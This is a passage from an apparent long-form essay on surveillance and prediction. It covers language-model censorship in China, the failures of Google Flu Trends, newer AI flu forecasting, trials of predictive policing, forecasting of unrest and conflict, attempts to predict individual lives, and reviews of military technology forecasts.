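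Heavy policing stopped most further protests within days. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. The protests were probably one reason, along with the economic cost and infections already spreading out of control. Police kept detaining participants after the policy changed. Cao Zhixin, a young editor in Beijing, had attended a vigil for the victims of the fire. The police questioned her and let her go, then detained her in late December and held her until April.

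Protesters have also adapted. In August 2025 a man named Qi Hong projected slogans against the Communist Party onto a building in Chongqing for about 50 minutes. He had set up the projector in a hotel room, left for Britain with his family, and switched it on from there. The police soon identified him but could not reach him. He had also left a camera in the room, and he published its footage of the officers who came to investigate, a small example of the two-way watching that Brin had wanted.

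### Language models in censorship and policing

Older censorship software looked mainly for banned words and images, so people got around it with puns and allusions. A language model can recognise what a sentence means. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* described a leaked Chinese data set of 133,000 texts for training such a model to find sensitive material. The priority topics included pollution, food safety, fraud and labour disputes. One text used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which can allude to a ruler losing power.

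The models also restrict what people can learn. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of them, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. A person who asks a chatbot instead of searching the web may never learn that a forbidden page exists.

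Most of the evidence on policing concerns plans. ASPI reported in December 2025 that Chinese institutions were developing models to follow public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which few censors can read. Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned an account whose user wanted help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn of their journeys. The proposal does not show that anyone built the system. Still, language models could clearly do much of the reading and checking that wore out officials in Xinjiang, which is why Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that AI could detect dissent before it spreads. The models could find plans for a protest in messages the police can read, but they could not find a protest that people had yet to discuss or decide on.

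### Spies with false identities

Surveillance has also made work harder for governments' own spies. In *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects*, the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2025) examined how well the FBI protects its staff and informants from "ubiquitous technical surveillance". This means connecting people to places and events through cameras, phone signals, payments, travel records and online activity. Some FBI and CIA officials called the threat "existential".

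The audit describes a 2018 case in which a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched people entering the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get records of his calls and movements, then followed him through the city's cameras to see whom he met. According to an FBI agent, the cartel used the information to intimidate and sometimes kill potential informants. Brin had predicted that "well-heeled criminals" would share the state's powers in his hypothetical city where only the police were meant to watch.

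A false identity now has to match many records. Border officers can store a traveller's face and fingerprints, so a spy who enters under one name may not be able to return under another. An invented person also needs years of plausible phone, bank and social-media history. Even anonymous records can identify someone. The audit cites a 2015 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90 percent of the time.

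After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, British police reconstructed the two suspects' journey from thousands of hours of camera footage. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public and leaked data, then used Russian passport and address records to identify the men as Russian military intelligence officers. The cameras and databases exposed the men's false names but did not prevent the attack. Spying has also continued in other forms. In 2025, the CIA published Chinese-language videos inviting officials to contact it online. "Existential" therefore probably overstates the danger to spying as a whole.

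### Where the forecasts were too high or too low

Barlow and Clinton underestimated surveillance most badly, because they expected governments to lose control of a network that became one of the best sources of information for those governments. Brin's forecast was much closer to what happened. Most places don't exactly match either of the two cities he imagined, but China is closer to the one where only the police are allowed to watch. Even in China, outsiders used satellite images and leaked documents to discover the camps in Xinjiang.

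CETC and the foreign critics who expected a universal score overestimated how precisely a government could judge individuals. China has become very good at tracing people and fairly good at deterring them. It has not shown that it can reliably tell who is about to act or what people think.

Deterrence can make people's opinions harder to learn. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked Chinese citizens directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90 percent said they did. The researchers also used a method that hides each person's answer. They gave some people a list of harmless statements, gave others the same list with a statement about the party added, and asked only how many statements each person agreed with. By comparing the averages, they estimated that true support was between 50 and 70 percent. A government that relied on what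 its citizens said openly would miss much of the opposition.

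## Google Flu Trends and the claim that data could replace theory

People often search for their symptoms when they feel ill. In November 2008 Google began using its records of these searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The service, Google Flu Trends, became the best-known test of the claim that enough data would make scientific theories unnecessary.

Chris Anderson had made that claim in *Wired* five months earlier. Scientists usually propose a model of how something works and then test it. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) wrote that this approach was "becoming obsolete" because computers could now find patterns in huge data sets without a hypothesis. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by their incoming links without knowing why one page was better than another, and translated languages without understanding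 them. Three days later, Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post from the university's technology policy centre, called the essay a "new low point" for *Wired*.

Anderson's claim covered all human behaviour, including crime and the course of people's lives, but predictions about flu were unusually easy to check because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, published an official figure every week. Flu Trends also seemed to work as Anderson had described, since software chose the search terms without using any knowledge of the disease.

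Google's researchers claimed much less than Anderson did. They estimated the current level of flu before the CDC had finished counting, which is closer to a visibility forecast than to a prediction forecast. They did not try to predict outbreaks, and they said that Flu Trends was not meant to replace official monitoring.

### How Flu Trends worked

Each week, doctors across the country tell the CDC what share of their patients' visits are for "influenza-like illness", meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published the results one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, published in *Nature* in February 2009, explained how they estimated the same share from searches:

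1. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and counted how often people made each one in every week from 2003 to 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week.
2. They tested every search term by itself in each of nine regions, using 128 weeks of CDC figures. Software fitted a relationship to 96 of the weeks and checked it on the other 32, then repeated this with different weeks held back. Testing every term in every region meant fitting 450 million models.
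3. They ranked the terms by their average match across the nine regions, because a useless term is much less likely to match all nine by luck than to match one.
4. They added together the searches for the highest-ranked terms and tried lists of different lengths. A list of 45 terms worked best. The 81st term, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.
5. They fitted one equation to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions):

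ln(*I* / (1 − *I*)) = *a* × ln(*Q* / (1 − *Q*)) + *e*

Here *I* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that use one of the 45 terms, *a* is a constant the software estimates from the data, and *e* is the error. When both shares are small, doubling *Q* multiplies *I* by about 2 to the power *a*.

In an account by the New York Academy of Sciences, Rajan Patel, one of the researchers, defended the automatic search for terms, saying that if the team had just guessed the most likely terms, "we could have had misses".

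Google's early estimates closely tracked the CDC's figures, with an average correlation of 0.90 in the weeks used to fit the equation and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such relationship. Google could produce an estimate within about a day, one to two weeks before the CDC. But Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a drug recall or a panic among healthy people could cause a false alarm.

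### The misses of 2009 and 2011–2013

In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States and started a pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues calculated in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013) that Flu Trends picked up only about 3 percent of the extra doctor visits caused by the first wave.

Google replaced the model that September. The new version had about 160 search terms, only 11 of them from the old list, and Google had fitted it to data that included the first wave. It did well in the second wave that autumn, but later it failed in the opposite direction. Olson and colleagues give these national peaks, as shares of all doctor visits:

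| Outbreak | Official peak | Flu Trends peak |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |

In 2012–13 Flu Trends also put the flu peak three weeks late. Its errors made headlines that winter, but they had started earlier. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

A much simpler method estimated current flu levels more accurately, using the time of year and CDC figures that were usually about two weeks old. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Flu Trends did.

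Google retrained the model in 2013. For the 2014–15 season it introduced another version, which used the CDC's figures as they came in (Stefansen, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, 2014). Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (Google, 2015) said the company would instead give its search data to the CDC and university researchers so they could build their own models.

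### Why the estimates went wrong

One suspected cause was overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data that will not recur. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, some useless terms were bound to match the flu data well by chance. If one in 100,000 did, there would be 500 of them. The researchers' top 100 terms included searches about high school basketball, though none of these were among the final 45.

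Searches about basketball tracked flu because both have their season in winter. The researchers had checked their model only against another ordinary winter, so they could not tell whether it was detecting flu or just the time of year. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that 28 percent of the searches in the original model were about antibiotics or related diseases such as strep throat, which are also common in winter. The model worked until a flu arrived in spring. A few more winters of data would not have fixed this, but epidemiologists already knew that a new strain could spread at any time of year.

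People also changed what they searched for. Almost half of the searches in the original model were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and in 2009 people made fewer of these searches than the amount of illness would suggest. In the winter of 2012–13, heavy news coverage may have led healthy people to look up flu, as Ginsberg and colleagues had feared. That coverage cannot explain all of the overestimates, though, because they lasted two years.

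Changes to Google's search engine better explain those errors. In June 2011 Google said it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might then be prompted to search for treatments. In February 2012 it said it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could produce more flu searches without any more flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors in Flu Trends. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google never published the full list of search terms and outsiders could not rerun the model.

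These errors arose without any deliberate adaptation. Hamas had worked to mislead Israeli intelligence, but nobody was trying to hide flu from Google.

Google could have caught most of the errors early. One week's error was usually similar to the next week's, so comparing the estimates with the latest CDC figures would have shown that they were running high. But until 2014 Google retrained the model only once a year and did not use CDC figures during the season.

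### Search data combined with official data

The same searches became useful once researchers combined them with the CDC's figures. Adding Flu Trends to the simple projection reduced the projection's average error from 0.311 to 0.232 percentage points, less than half the error of Flu Trends alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), whose criticism had made the failure widely known, stressed in *Twitter* that Flu Trends' problems were not inherent to big data.

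*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) introduced a model that combined the CDC's past flu figures, including those from the same time in earlier years, with individual search terms. Every week the software refitted the model to the previous two years of data and dropped the terms that no longer helped. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 candidate terms. If a term began to mislead, the model gave it less weight within weeks.

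The table compares ARGO with other methods over past seasons. Each number is a method's typical error divided by the error from simply repeating the previous week's official figure, so anything above 1 is worse than doing almost nothing:

| Method | 2009–2015 | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Projection from official figures | 0.96 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| The same projection plus Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
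| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

In 2012–13, adding Flu Trends to the projection made it slightly worse, so how researchers combined the data mattered. Google's own estimates were most accurate in 2014–15, after the company started using official figures during the season.

Kandula and Shaman (2019) defended Flu Trends more directly in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They pointed out that critics had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, although officials at the time had only provisional ones. Flu Trends was still less accurate than the provisional figures on average. But correcting it with official data from the previous three weeks cut its squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, making it more accurate than the provisional figures. The corrected version also improved forecasts of flu up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region.

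### Outbreak forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Dozens of research teams now send the CDC forecasts every week during the flu season. Each forecast gives a likely range for the number of hospital patients. The CDC combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which usually does better than any one team's. The test is demanding because the teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answer.

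AI has improved quickly at forecasting flu. A team at the University of North Carolina took the kind of AI that fills in missing parts of pictures and adapted it to forecast the rest of a flu season. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the model ranked 24th of 27 by average error in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later, though only 11th on a measure of relative performance.

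Google also returned to the field with a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, scores them on past data and keeps improving the most promising ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported that it would have beaten the CDC's Covid ensemble by 11 percent in 2024–25. But Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that almost all of this gain came from data the CDC's teams could not have seen. Hospitals often correct their numbers later, and Google's system had used the corrected numbers. The two were equally accurate where the latest number had barely changed, but Google's system appeared to be 31 percent better where it had changed by more than a quarter.

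Martinson, Brenner and colleagues then used a revised version to make live forecasts of flu, Covid and RSV, another respiratory virus, in the 2025–26 season (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). It consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles and, according to Bracher and Funk, ranked first for all three diseases. Flu Trends also had an excellent first season, so one winter does not prove lasting success. But the new system faced much stronger competition, and it forecast future hospital admissions, while Flu Trends estimated current illness.

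More information has not always produced better forecasts. People who bet on flu through the online prediction market Polymarket could use any news or model they liked. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that the market did worse than most of the CDC's teams in early 2026, and that adding its forecasts to the ensemble barely improved it. Few people traded in these markets, so busier ones might do better.

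The size of a coming flu season is still hard to predict. In Pennsylvania, weekly flu admissions peaked at 4,318 in 2024–25, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) reports that neither a statistical model nor a group of experts had given such a peak more than a 7 percent chance. The experts did better than the model at predicting how common one type of flu virus would be.

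### What survived of Anderson's claim

Anderson's example of translation has held up well. Software that learned from enormous amounts of text replaced software built on linguists' rules, and it now translates very well. But text directly records how people use language, whereas a search for "fever" is an indirect sign of flu, and a change to a website can alter what that search means.

The claim that data could replace theory and measurement proved wrong for flu. Google had far more data than the CDC, yet old official figures were more accurate than its search-based estimates. The narrower claim, that new data can improve forecasts when researchers combine it with official counts and knowledge of the disease, was right. Martinson and colleagues' system turns epidemiologists' theories into programs and uses counts of hospital patients to decide which programs to keep. Better AI may need less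 help from human theorists, but without new patient counts nobody could tell when its forecasts had started to go wrong.

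## Predicting crimes, unrest and the course of lives

Flu forecasters predict how many people in a region will fall ill, and hospital counts soon show whether they were right. Chris Anderson's 2008 claim also covered harder cases. Police try to predict which street will have the next burglary, intelligence agencies try to predict which country will have the next uprising, and social scientists try to predict which children will struggle at school.

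### How software predicts where crime will happen

PredPol, a California company, sold the best-known crime-prediction program to American police departments. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain its algorithm, which came from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates a crime rate for each one:

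λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here λ is the expected rate of crime in the square at time *t*, and μ is the square's usual rate, which the software estimates from the past year's records. Each *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier crime there. Every crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime leads to θ more. Every morning the software marks the 20 squares with the highest rates for each shift, and officers visit them when they have time.

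### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a human analyst separately chose squares, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map.

In the Southwest division, the researchers tested each method on days when officers were not using its map. The software's squares covered about 1.3 percent of the division and contained 4.7 percent of its burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The analyst's squares contained 2.1 percent, and random squares would have contained about 1 percent. The software therefore did better than the analyst but still missed about 95 percent of these crimes. It also beat an analyst in two districts of Kent, in England.

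The trial's best-known result, a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, is less convincing. Mohler and colleagues got it by comparing days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less. On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. On analyst days, the drop was about half as large and not statistically significant. The 7.4 percent figure does not come from comparing crime totals on software days and analyst days. In the Foothill division, for example, there were 346 crimes on the 62 software days and 347 on the 62 analyst days.

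But the trial did not randomize patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they were not answering calls, so they may have had less time to patrol on days with many crimes. The difference between the two estimates is also well within the margin of error. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the software predicted crime better than analysts did, but only weak evidence that it prevented more crime. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others served on its board of advisors.

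The software's map also changed little. On average, 97 percent of its squares in Southwest appeared again the next day, and 62 percent were still there a month later. Much of its success probably came from marking blocks that usually had a lot of crime.

### The Shreveport experiment

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model they had built to predict property crime. Three districts received maps of blocks where the model gave at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. Three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes, and both groups paid officers overtime to work in the marked areas. RAND evaluated the experiment and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

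This test was weak because it covered only six districts, their monthly crime counts varied widely, and commanders never held the meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics. By the end, officers were spending less than 40 percent as much time on the programme each month as at the start. In two of the districts, crime fell by 35 percent relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when officers were working hardest, but the improvement did not last.

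RAND also suggested that the predictions may have given officers little information beyond what an ordinary crime map showed. The predicted areas changed so little that analysts decided to run the model once a month instead of once a week. This fits the evidence from Los Angeles.

### The count in Plainfield

The news organisation The Markup checked PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 matched a crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate of less than half a percent. The journalists had left out predictions for places that officers visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime.

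The rate is low partly because the software made 80 predictions a day, while victims and officers reported only 336 crimes of the predicted types in nearly ten months. Even if every one of those crimes had matched one prediction, only about 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been right. The share of crimes that the software predicted is a fairer measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts that share at 10 percent, or 34 crimes, and judges the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

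Still, an officer who watched a marked square for a whole shift would have seen the predicted crime less than once in 200 shifts. Plainfield's police paid $20,500 for the first year and said they had hardly used the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 Chicago's police began to rank people as well as places. Commander Jonathan Lewin, who ran the programme, told *The Verge* in 2014, "This is about saving lives" (quoted in the AI Incident Database). The first version of the list predicted homicide victims rather than perpetrators. It counted how often police had arrested a person with someone who was later killed, and added indirect links through one other person.

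Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the 426 people on that first list for a year. In that time 405 people were killed in Chicago, three of whom were on the list. That is 0.7 percent of the people listed, about 233 times the rate for Chicagoans without a criminal record. The police had found a group in very great danger, but more than 99 percent of the city's victims were not in it.

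People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not. Senior officers had given district commanders almost no guidance on how to help, so police mostly just contacted people on the list more often. Those people were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on only nine people arrested. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers used this list of likely victims to look for suspects after shootings.

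Chicago's police replied that the study covered an early version and that most of the failures were in how officers had used it, according to Fortune (2016). The developers said that 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far more precise than the early version, but if the figure includes arrests, police attention to people on the list may have raised it. Chicago abandoned the programme in 2019.

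### How police records feed back into predictions

Crime-prediction software learns from police records, which depend partly on where officers patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more. If the software then sends every patrol to the first neighbourhood, officers will record new offences only there. After 100 more recorded offences, the totals will be 160 and 40, and the forecast will seem to have been right.

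*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why predictive policing software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of true crime rates. It also shows how to correct for this by adjusting the software's input data so that crimes discovered in heavily patrolled places do not count for too much. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and poorer neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

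The problem is smaller for crimes that victims report themselves, such as the burglaries and car thefts in the Los Angeles trial. Ensign and Friedler found that such reports weaken the feedback but do not remove it. Victims also differ in how often they call the police, so even a perfect forecast of reported crime would not accurately predict crime as a whole.

### Crime prediction today

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. In the United States, by contrast, Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and asking local police to stop drivers whom nobody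 suspected of a specific crime, according to a 404 Media report described in Techdirt's *Predictive policing* in September 2026.

Britain's Ministry of Justice started its Homicide Prediction Project in January 2023 to study whether data can show who is likely to kill. Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses as well as suspects, according to *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* by Statewatch, a civil liberties charity. The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction and self-harm to be especially useful. It told Statewatch that it wanted to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide" (Desmarais, 2025). The ministry has called the work research, but its documents also mention "future operationalisation". It later renamed the project "sharing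 data to improve risk assessment", according to a *Guardian* article in Statewatch's *Media coverage*.

England and Wales have between 500 and 600 homicides a year, or about one for every 100,000 people. If the ministry found a group whose members were 100 times as likely as average to kill, about 999 in every 1,000 of them would kill nobody that year. It might be sensible to offer the group drug treatment or extra probation visits, but membership would be a very poor reason to detain anyone.

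### Forecasting unrest and war

In 2016 Andrew Hallman, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, said the agency could forecast some social unrest three to five days ahead. The CIA did not publish the forecasts, so outsiders cannot count the misses and false alarms. Two other American systems are better documented publicly.

DARPA began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Software read millions of news stories and recorded who had done what to whom, such as a government arresting protesters. Several statistical models combined these records with facts about each country to forecast rebellions, ethnic violence and other crises in Asia and the Pacific. DARPA wanted forecasts that were at least 80 percent accurate, and its programme manager, Sean O'Brien, reported in 2010 that the best team had broadly succeeded.

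That figure sounds better than it is, because most countries stay in the same condition from one quarter to the next, so a model can score well by forecasting that peace and wars will continue. The useful forecasts are those that predict a change. *Wired*, drawing on O'Brien's article, reported in 2011 that ICEWS had placed only 4 of 16 crises in the right quarter and 9 in the right year.

EMBERS, a system that Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Virginia Tech built for the intelligence agencies' research arm, did much better at a narrower task. From November 2012 it read tweets, news, blogs and other public data and issued dozens of alerts a day about protests in Latin America. Each alert gave a date, a place, the kind of people involved and their grievance. An outside organisation, MITRE, compared the alerts with events in local newspapers. In the third year, 87 percent of the alerts were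 correct, they covered 79 percent of the events, and they came an average of nearly ten days before the newspaper reports.

This is one of the clearest successes among the forecasts about prediction. Protests are well suited to prediction because organisers often announce them in public to attract a crowd, so EMBERS was partly detecting plans that people had already stated. The scoring was also fairly generous, because an alert could match a protest up to a week from the date it gave, which makes a match more likely in countries where people protest nearly every day. But EMBERS did follow the rise and fall of Brazil's huge protests in June 2013, which was harder than predicting an ordinary week.

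Civil wars are much rarer than protests, and fewer people announce them in advance. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries, and whether the state discriminated against minorities. Two years ahead, it distinguished countries that would fall into serious instability from the rest with more than 80 percent accuracy. But only about 2 percent of countries fall into such instability in a given year. If the model correctly classified 80 percent of each group in a set of 160 countries, it would give about 3 correct warnings and 31 false ones.

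ViEWS, a forecasting project run from Uppsala and Oslo, tests models against the assumption that recent violence will continue. In its first competition, researchers forecast how deaths from armed conflict in African countries would change between October 2020 and March 2021. A forecast of no change was hard to beat on some measures, even though a major war began in Ethiopia's Tigray region during those months. A combination of the entries did better than the average entry, as in flu forecasting.

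For its next competition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, ViEWS asked for the probability of different death tolls. One of its benchmarks treats each of the previous 12 monthly totals as equally likely. It uses no theory or political data, but it reflects both a country's usual level of violence and how much that level varies. To improve on it, a more complicated model has to add information that those 12 totals do not contain.

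The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use the term "hard problem" for predicting conflict in countries without recent violence. They found that changes in the topics of news articles gave some warning in these countries, while the history of violence gave almost none. A government that wants to prevent wars needs this kind of forecast most, because it already knows which countries are fighting.

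### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised a public test of whether data can predict individual lives. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American children from birth, with nearly 13,000 variables for each family. Teams received the data up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on other families, whose outcomes were kept secret.

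The score was the share of variance explained:

*R*² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone scores 0. In 2020 the organisers published the results from 160 teams. The best model scored about 0.23 for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and about 0.19 for school grades. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between about 0.03 and 0.06.

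A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was a measure from age nine that was related to the outcome. The teams used many different methods but made very similar predictions, and they tended to be badly wrong about the same children. More advanced statistics therefore added little, at least with the data the teams had.

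### Danish life histories

Denmark's government has far more complete records. In December 2023 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on the records of about six million Danes. They represented each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change in income, and used the kind of AI developed for language to find patterns in these sequences. The model estimated whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It did about 11 percent better than the next-best method on the researchers' main measure.

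Newspapers reported that the life2vec model could predict death with 78 percent accuracy. That figure came from a test group in which about half the people had died, but only about 1.5 percent of Danes of the same age die within four years. If the model caught 78 percent of those who would die and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the rest, only about 5 percent of the people it flagged in the whole population would die. Predicting that everyone would live would be right 98.5 percent of the time but useless to a doctor.

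A larger health model, Delphi-2M, followed in September 2025. Researchers trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to estimate the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. About 76 percent of the time on average, it assigned a higher risk to a person who would soon develop a disease than to someone of the same age and sex who would not. When the researchers tested it on 1.9 million Danes without retraining it, it still did so about 67 percent of the time.

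### Rates for groups and events for individuals

These models can be useful even though they cannot predict what will happen to a particular person. Take 10,000 people who each have a 1.5 percent chance of dying within four years. If their deaths are independent, about 150 will die, and the total will nearly always fall between 115 and 185. An insurer can use that estimate to set prices, and a hospital can use it to plan beds, without knowing which people will die.

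The Chicago list shows how an estimate that is accurate for a group can mislead when applied to one person. A 0.7 percent risk of being killed was extraordinarily high and would have justified offering help to all 426 people. It did not justify telling an officer that any one of them was about to be killed, let alone about to shoot someone. Group estimates also go wrong when the conditions behind them change for everyone at once, as in a pandemic or a war, because the errors no longer cancel out.

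### Missing data or chance

Researchers disagree about why so much of each person's life remains unpredictable, but one possibility is that the data leaves out what matters. For a study published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to find out why predictions had failed. They found that surveys had missed some important facts, measured others badly, and could not include events after the prediction date. The models also had too few families to learn from. Better AI and larger samples can reduce this last kind of error, and today's methods are much stronger than those the teams used in 2017.

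The other possibility is that small accidents change outcomes so much that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict them. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had found experimental evidence for this in 2006. They let about 14,000 people download unknown songs from a website and divided many of them into eight groups, whose members could see which songs were popular in their own group. All eight groups began with the same 48 songs and no downloads, yet different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but otherwise a song's success depended largely on early luck.

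Many events fall between these two explanations. If a parent loses a job when the child is 13, the loss looks like chance in a survey that ends when the child is nine, but the employer may have planned the layoffs months before. Someone with the company's emails could have predicted the job loss then, but not four years earlier, before anyone had decided on the layoffs. More data should therefore improve short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. The best test is to keep adding data and improving the models and see whether accuracy keeps rising. Life2vec's gain over older methods suggests that records contain patterns nobody had used before, but it does not show how close to certain those records could make a forecast about one person.

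## Which kinds of forecast failed, and why

Two reviews published in 2018 graded forecasts of military technology from around the 1990s, and both found the forecasters mostly right. For one of them, Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a military adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists marked the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76, but it varied widely by type of technology:

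| Type of technology | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Direct-fire weapons | 0.50 |

The three information technologies together averaged 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. R. E. Albright, who graded the forecasts of 1967, had found a similar gap and suggested that it arose because computers and communications were already getting cheaper and better at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

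Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the system existed, whatever its effect in war. This limits how far their scores support the people who forecast a transparent world, whose main subject was sensors and networks. One of the 81 statements they scored is that a commander "will be able to see every enemy platform on a screen". Under their rule, a system that did this in a successful test would make the statement true, even if no commander ever had such a screen in a real battle. The scores also leave out vague claims and technologies that nobody forecast.

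In the other review, O'Hanlon assessed his own forecasts. In 2000 he had sorted 29 military technologies by how fast he expected them to advance over the next twenty years. He expected moderate progress in 19, fast progress in 8, and revolutionary progress in computer hardware and software. In 2018 he left 19 ratings unchanged, lowered 7, raised 3, and gave himself an A-minus. The two reviews overlap because his book was a source for 33 of Kott and Perconti's statements.

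O'Hanlon's grade looks less impressive beside a baseline, meaning a simple rule that takes no skill. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy's survey of such studies, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, criticises them for rarely making this comparison. By his own revised ratings, someone who predicted moderate progress for all 29 technologies would have got 24 right, compared with O'Hanlon's 19. Of the eight technologies he expected to advance fast, seven advanced more slowly and robotics advanced faster. But the simple rule would have missed all three technologies that turned out to be revolutionary. O'Hanlon had put computer hardware and software in his top class and robotics in the next. Those forecasts would have been more useful to a defence planner than five extra correct answers about things like fuels and explosives.

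He expected computers to improve enormously, but did not foresee how vulnerable they would make weapons and supply systems to hackers. By 2018 he thought this vulnerability might be the most consequential development of the whole period. It was his most serious miss, but it does not affect the count because it was not on his list of 29.

### The eight cases compared

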